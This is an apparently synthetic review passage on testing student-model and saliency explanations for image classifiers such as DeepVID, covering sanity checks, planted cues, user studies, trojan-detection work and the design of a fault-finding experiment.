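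Multiplying gradients by pixels gave a mixed result that matters for DeepVID. The signs of the values changed almost as soon as the last layers were randomized, so the map was sensitive to the network. But the object remained clearly visible, especially on MNIST, where most of the map is zero because the background is black. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the maps of a network trained on random labels for legitimate explanations.

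DeepVID's contribution maps have the same form, with the student's weights in place of the gradients. They would probably still show the digit if the teacher were an untrained network. The student's weights could make this worse because, if they start at zero, they tend to take on the digit's shape. The test should therefore compare the signed values of the two maps numerically instead of judging them by eye.

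In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the result depends on the task. In an MNIST image, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a correct map of a trained network may resemble that of a random one even if the method works well. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits and trained two networks on the same images, one to name the digit and the other to name the addition. Both were 99% accurate. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now highlighted the digit for one network and the added shape for the other.

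This makes guided backpropagation look better, but it also shows that the check is easy to pass. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their two-network experiment would still be a very good test for DeepVID. The images, and therefore the VAE and the neighbours, would be the same for both teachers, so any difference between the students' maps would come from the teachers or from random variation in training.

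### Planting the answer

Researchers can also train the teacher to rely on a cue they have added to the images, then automatically score a map by how much of it falls on the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a small patch to CIFAR-10 images and measures what share of the top 10% of pixels falls inside it. The share rose as the patch became more common in the training images and the classifier relied on it more.

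The share of top pixels inside the patch is hard to interpret without knowing what random and perfect maps would score. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the top 10% is about 102 pixels. If the patch were 5 by 5 pixels, a random map would place about 2.4% of its top pixels inside it, and a perfect map would place 25 of 102, or about 25%. A seemingly low score of 20% would therefore be excellent.

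The original classifier must also use the cue. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) plants shortcuts such as a hospital marker in medical images, and scores explanations only on inputs where the classifier follows the shortcut despite contradictory evidence. This is sensible because a map that doesn't highlight the marker is correct if the classifier didn't use it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) instead varies the strength of the cue by adding a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images. It trains a separate classifier at each level and checks whether the importance given to real concepts falls as the classifiers depend more on the block.

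*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests maps on images of circles, squares and triangles placed over crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds don't predict the shape, so a good map should highlight only the shape. This test can detect a map that wrongly highlights the background, but it is less reliable for finer differences, because a classifier could recognise a square by one corner, and a faithful map would then score lower for leaving out the other three.

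Planted cues are usually simple and local, so a method that finds a coloured block may still miss something like a sepia tone. If the method uses generated neighbours, the generator must also be able to reproduce and vary the cue. A planted-cue test would therefore check the VAE and the student together, which is useful because users depend on both.

### Tests of student-based maps so far

The table covers the DeepVID patent, Hua and colleagues' paper, and the experiments described earlier with LIME and students trained in a latent space.

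| Test | DeepVID | Re-label distillation | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | MNIST | ImageNet | LIME, on several data sets |
| Insertion | Not reported | ImageNet | LIME, on several data sets |
| Random order of pixels as a control | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| More than one replacement value | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Retraining after removal | Not reported | Not reported | – |
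| Teacher with random weights | Not reported | Not reported | – |
| Planted cue or known rule | Not reported | Not reported | LIME missed a planted square; students in a latent space largely recovered known rules about flowers |

Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests and Adebayo and colleagues' random-weight tests covered only methods based on the teacher's gradients, so their results don't apply to students. The known-rule test on flowers is the most encouraging result for students, but those students used named attributes instead of pixels.

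Most of the missing tests would run quickly for DeepVID on MNIST. The maps ROAR needs for all 70,000 digits would take under ten hours on a laptop, at less than half a second each, and retraining a network as small as LeNet takes little time. Maps for the 202,599 celebrity faces, at 19 seconds each, would take about 45 days. A random-weight test needs far fewer maps. It would take less than ten minutes with 500 digits and two teachers, one trained and one untrained.

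## Do these explanations help people find a classifier's faults?

A map can highlight the right pixels and still not help the reader. Researchers have asked people how much they like an explanation, measured how well people predict the classifier's output after seeing the explanation, and counted how often people find a fault they weren't told about. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. For someone who has to repair a classifier, finding faults is mostly what matters.

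### What approval and recognition show

DeepVID's case studies with deep learning experts mainly show whether people like the tool. In a case study, experts usually try a tool on some examples and give their opinions. If nobody does the same job without the tool, researchers can't tell what the experts would have noticed from the misclassified images alone. Researchers also can't check the experts' conclusions if they don't know what is wrong with the classifier.

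*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) directly measured which explanations people prefer for automated decisions, such as those on credit applications. In a pilot study with 20 people, the counterfactuals they preferred matched those that scored best on standard closeness measures in only 63.81% of cases, so closeness is a poor guide to what people like. The study didn't test whether the preferred explanations taught people anything true about the model.

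A user study in *Explaining in Style* tested whether people could recognise the features that StylEx edits. Participants saw two animations of one feature changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same feature. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. The range was 65% to 91% for features that an earlier method picked from an ordinary GAN. Other participants described each feature in one to four words. For each of StylEx's features except one, all the descriptions had a word in common, such as "glasses" for the main feature of the age classifier.

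This is useful because an analyst can't test a suspicion they can't put into words. But participants could answer every question without knowing anything about the classifier. On the leaf images, they recognised the features from the two methods almost equally well (92% and 91%). Yet editing up to ten of the earlier method's features changed the classifier's label for only 14.6% of the images, far fewer than editing StylEx's features did.

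### Predicting what the classifier will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps help people predict a classifier. Each of 1,150 participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its labels for seven new images, and did this three times. Some participants also saw saliency maps while they studied. Nobody saw maps during the test, because a map might give away the label without teaching anything about the classifier. The usefulness of an explanation after $K$ study images is

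$$U_K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's label, $\psi^{(K)}$ is a person who studied with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ is a person who studied the same images without them.

The experiment used three classifiers. One distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, another separated two plant families with similarly shaped leaves, and the third was a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds. Each group had about 30 people.

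| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| A map made without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Gradient times pixel | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |

Grad-CAM's usefulness for the huskies is 1.34 (82.5 / 61.6), a large benefit. People could predict well only by working out that the background mattered, which is close to finding a fault. SmoothGrad was significantly better than predictions alone for huskies and leaves. Multiplying gradients by pixels, the method most like DeepVID's contribution maps, was not significantly better for any of the three classifiers.

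No saliency map helped with the foxes, the case most like ordinary diagnosis. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a saliency map shows which parts of an image the classifier uses, but not which properties of those parts it uses. If a map highlights the ears of both species, the user still doesn't know whether their size, shape or colour matters. Edited images could show this, but the experiment didn't include any.

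The deletion scores didn't predict how useful the maps were to people, and some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful. Deletion tests are still worth running, since a map that misdescribes the classifier will mislead anyone who trusts it, but they can't replace tests with users.

### Finding a fault that nobody mentioned

The best-known evidence that a student can expose a fault also comes from a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people whether they trusted it before and after seeing LIME's explanations, and found that the explanations helped them detect its reliance on snow. The same people answered both times, though, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Snow is also an easy case for LIME, because it fills whole patches of the image.

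A larger study, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. Some of the classifiers relied on a false cue that the researchers had planted. One group of participants knew that there might be false cues, and the other didn't. They rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

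| Shown to participants | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, with warning | Faulty, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV made people a little more doubtful about the faulty classifiers, but no explanation led them to reject one. With a warning, only TCAV led them to reject one. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it works best for someone who already suspects the right cue.

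The ratings only roughly measure whether people found the fault. In pilot studies for another experiment, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) found that people would call a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking participants what was wrong and checking their answers would have been clearer.

The last row of the table is indirect evidence about students. Adebayo and colleagues estimated which training images had most influenced a prediction by training a linear student on the network's internal responses. The student's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. Seeing the selected images didn't help participants reject faulty classifiers, but participants never saw the student's weights, so this is only weak evidence against maps like DeepVID's.

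*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown false cues. But it relies on an automatic measure, and a program may be able to tell the explanations of faulty and sound classifiers apart even when a person who sees only one classifier's explanations notices nothing odd.

### Edited images against a plain grid

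Sixt and colleagues ran the most relevant test of generated images, because they compared using these images with looking at the classifier's predictions. They made pictures of two imaginary animals built from blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in the position of their legs. They also made colour and block shape correlate with the type of animal, so that a classifier could learn to use them.

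Their classifier was an invertible network, which turns an image into a list of features $\varphi(x)$ and can turn any such list back into an image. The classifier's score is $w \cdot \varphi(x) + b$, and an edited image is

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big)$$

This changes the score by exactly $\alpha\, w \cdot w$. The generator and the classifier are the same network, so no information is lost between them. Most analysts would have a less favourable setting for edited images.

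One group saw rows of edited images, and another saw a grid of 50 unedited images sorted by the classifier's score. Participants then decided whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table gives each group's share of correct answers, based on 62 people who saw the edited images and 71 who saw the grid.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Grid | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100% |
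| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The difference between the averages wasn't statistically significant, although a study with groups of this size could easily miss a small benefit. Edited images helped many more people notice the colour bias, which is hard to see in a grid because both animals come in both colours. But they also misled more people into thinking the background was relevant, an example of the by-product problem with counterfactual images. The edits changed the background only about a fifteenth as much as they changed leg position, yet 12 of the 21 people who mentioned the background change concluded that it was relevant.

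In fairness to those 12 people, the distinction between relevant and irrelevant attributes wasn't very clear. Changing the block shape flipped 3.9% of the classifier's predictions, bending the animal flipped 3.6%, and changing the background flipped 2.6%. Block shape counted as relevant because its effect had a consistent direction, while the effects of the other two were essentially random.

Another group saw automatically discovered concepts, displayed as highlighted regions, and got only 32.2% of the answers right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The highlights often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't show whether its colour, shape or posture mattered. A student's pixel weights could well have the same problem.

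### Planted faults in a photograph classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50. Each trojan makes the network give a wrong label when a certain trigger appears. For example, they made forks trigger the label "cicada" by giving that label to some training photographs that contained forks. Other triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley, or visual styles, such as wood grain.

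They then ran nine tools that generate or assemble images to make the network give the wrong label. A separate group of 100 people tested each tool, and another group saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, people testing a single tool saw ten of its images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked for style triggers. Two of the most successful tools use an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong label.

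Finding a real fault would probably be harder. Participants knew that there was a fault, and the right answer was always on the list. Casper and colleagues also note that networks tend to learn trojans very strongly. The study had no group without a tool, so it doesn't show how much the generated images improve on ordinary ones. For example, photographs of forks labelled "cicada" might have revealed the fork trigger just as well.

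Saliency maps did poorly on the same network, even with the unfair advantage of images that already contained a pasted trigger. Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods, and most did not consistently mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports better tools from a later competition. The best earlier tool had led people to the right trigger 49% of the time, and an entry that fine-tuned an image generator set a new record. The teams also had to name four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Two of the five entries identified all four: the record-setting generator and a method that ranked written concepts by their effect on the network, without generating images. Both compared the faulty network with a clean one, which is usually unavailable when a classifier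 has learned its faults from ordinary training data. Style triggers remained very hard to identify.

### Can a model stand in for the participants?

Studies with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers let a model read the explanations instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one "agent" model to predict another model's outputs with the help of explanations, and a second agent to do it without them. The score is the difference in accuracy:

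$$\text{Sim} = \text{ACC}_{\text{with explanations}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{without}}$$

If the agents reach 90% with the explanations and 88% without them, only 2 percentage points are credited to the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives the same prediction task to people and to language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can complete such tests without using the explanations.

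All three concern explanations of language models, but the same risk applies to images. A capable vision-language model might guess a classifier's label from the photograph alone, so its success would reveal little about the map. It could also pick up patterns in a map that are too faint for people to see. But a model can also do worse than people. When Casper and colleagues gave their trigger questions to CLIP, it did worse and less consistently than people did. Testing explanations on language models makes most sense when a language model will do the diagnosis, as in the automated agent SAIA.

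### What the INFICOND study measured

*INFICOND* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that distills a large image classifier into linear students, one for each class. Each student takes scores for 584 named concepts as input, so its weights are easy to read. If users think a concept has too much or too little influence, they can turn it down or up. The tool then retrains the student with an upper or lower limit on that concept's weight.

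Ten computer science graduate students used the tool for about half an hour each. Their task was to improve the student models for "bicycle" and "tv monitor" until the models performed at least as well as the teacher. All ten succeeded, taking an average of seven minutes for the bicycle and four for the monitor, and they rated the tool highly. The study had no comparison group.

This shows that people could control the student, but not that they understood the teacher. The teacher stayed the same throughout, and a student that outperforms its teacher has to disagree with it on some images. Huang and colleagues mention "autobus" in the student for dining tables as an example of a concept to turn down. If the student learned this odd association from the teacher, then the teacher has a fault that an analyst should know about, and turning the concept down would hide it. Some participants felt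 that their changes brought the student closer to their own reasoning, which may well have made it a worse explanation of the teacher.

*InFiConD*, a 2024 preprint by Huang, He and colleagues, concluded in its abstract that users could "understand how knowledge is transferred". The 2026 abstract drops this phrase and says the tool supports distillation and fine-tuning, which fits the evidence better. The interface does show where student and teacher disagree, which could help people understand the teacher. A direct test would ask users to predict the teacher's labels for new images, or to name a concept the teacher wrongly relies on.

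### How to test a student paired with a generator

The evidence that generated images help people find faults is better than the evidence that student models do. Sixt and colleagues scored people's answers against known biases and included a fair comparison group, and Casper and colleagues scored them against known triggers. For student models, the closest equivalent is the LIME study, which had no separate comparison group. None of these experiments gave people a student trained on generated neighbours, so they can't show whether DeepVID's combination of the two works better than either alone.

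A suitable test would start with several classifiers, most with one planted fault and some with none. One classifier might call any slanted 4 a 9, and another might rely on a small mark in the corner. Researchers should first confirm that each faulty classifier uses its planted cue. Adebayo and colleagues did this by adding the cue to images that the classifier had put in other classes. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue changed its label to the expected wrong class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

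The researchers would then assign people at random to one of three groups, all with the same amount of time:

| Group | Misclassified images and the teacher's probabilities | Generated neighbours with the teacher's labels | Student's maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | Yes | No | No |
| Generator only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If people with the full tool do no better than those with only the generator, the student model isn't helping. Participants should describe the fault in their own words, because a list of options would hint at the answer. Judges would then compare each description with the planted fault, without knowing which group it came from.

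The sound classifiers show how often people report faults that don't exist. Suppose that 60% of people with the full tool find the real faults, compared with 50% of people with only examples, but that 45% of the full-tool group also report a fault in a sound classifier, compared with 10% of the examples-only group. The tool would then help people find slightly more faults but also lead to many more false alarms. Whether it is worthwhile would depend on how easily people can check their suspicions.

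The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n \approx 7.8\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates in the two groups. If each person examines one faulty classifier, detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 94 people per group, and a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 380. Ten participants, as in the INFICOND study, would be far too few.

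The faults should also differ in how well the generator can reproduce them. A VAE trained on ordinary digits can vary slant but probably can't draw a mark in the corner. The full tool might therefore help people find a fault involving slant but distract them from one involving a corner mark, and averaging the results for both faults would hide the difference.

Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one method with their grid, using 80 people in each group, would cost about £1,400. That estimate is for members of the public, who can learn to judge digits or block animals in a few minutes. DeepVID is intended for deep learning experts, who might learn more from the maps but would be much harder to recruit in such numbers.
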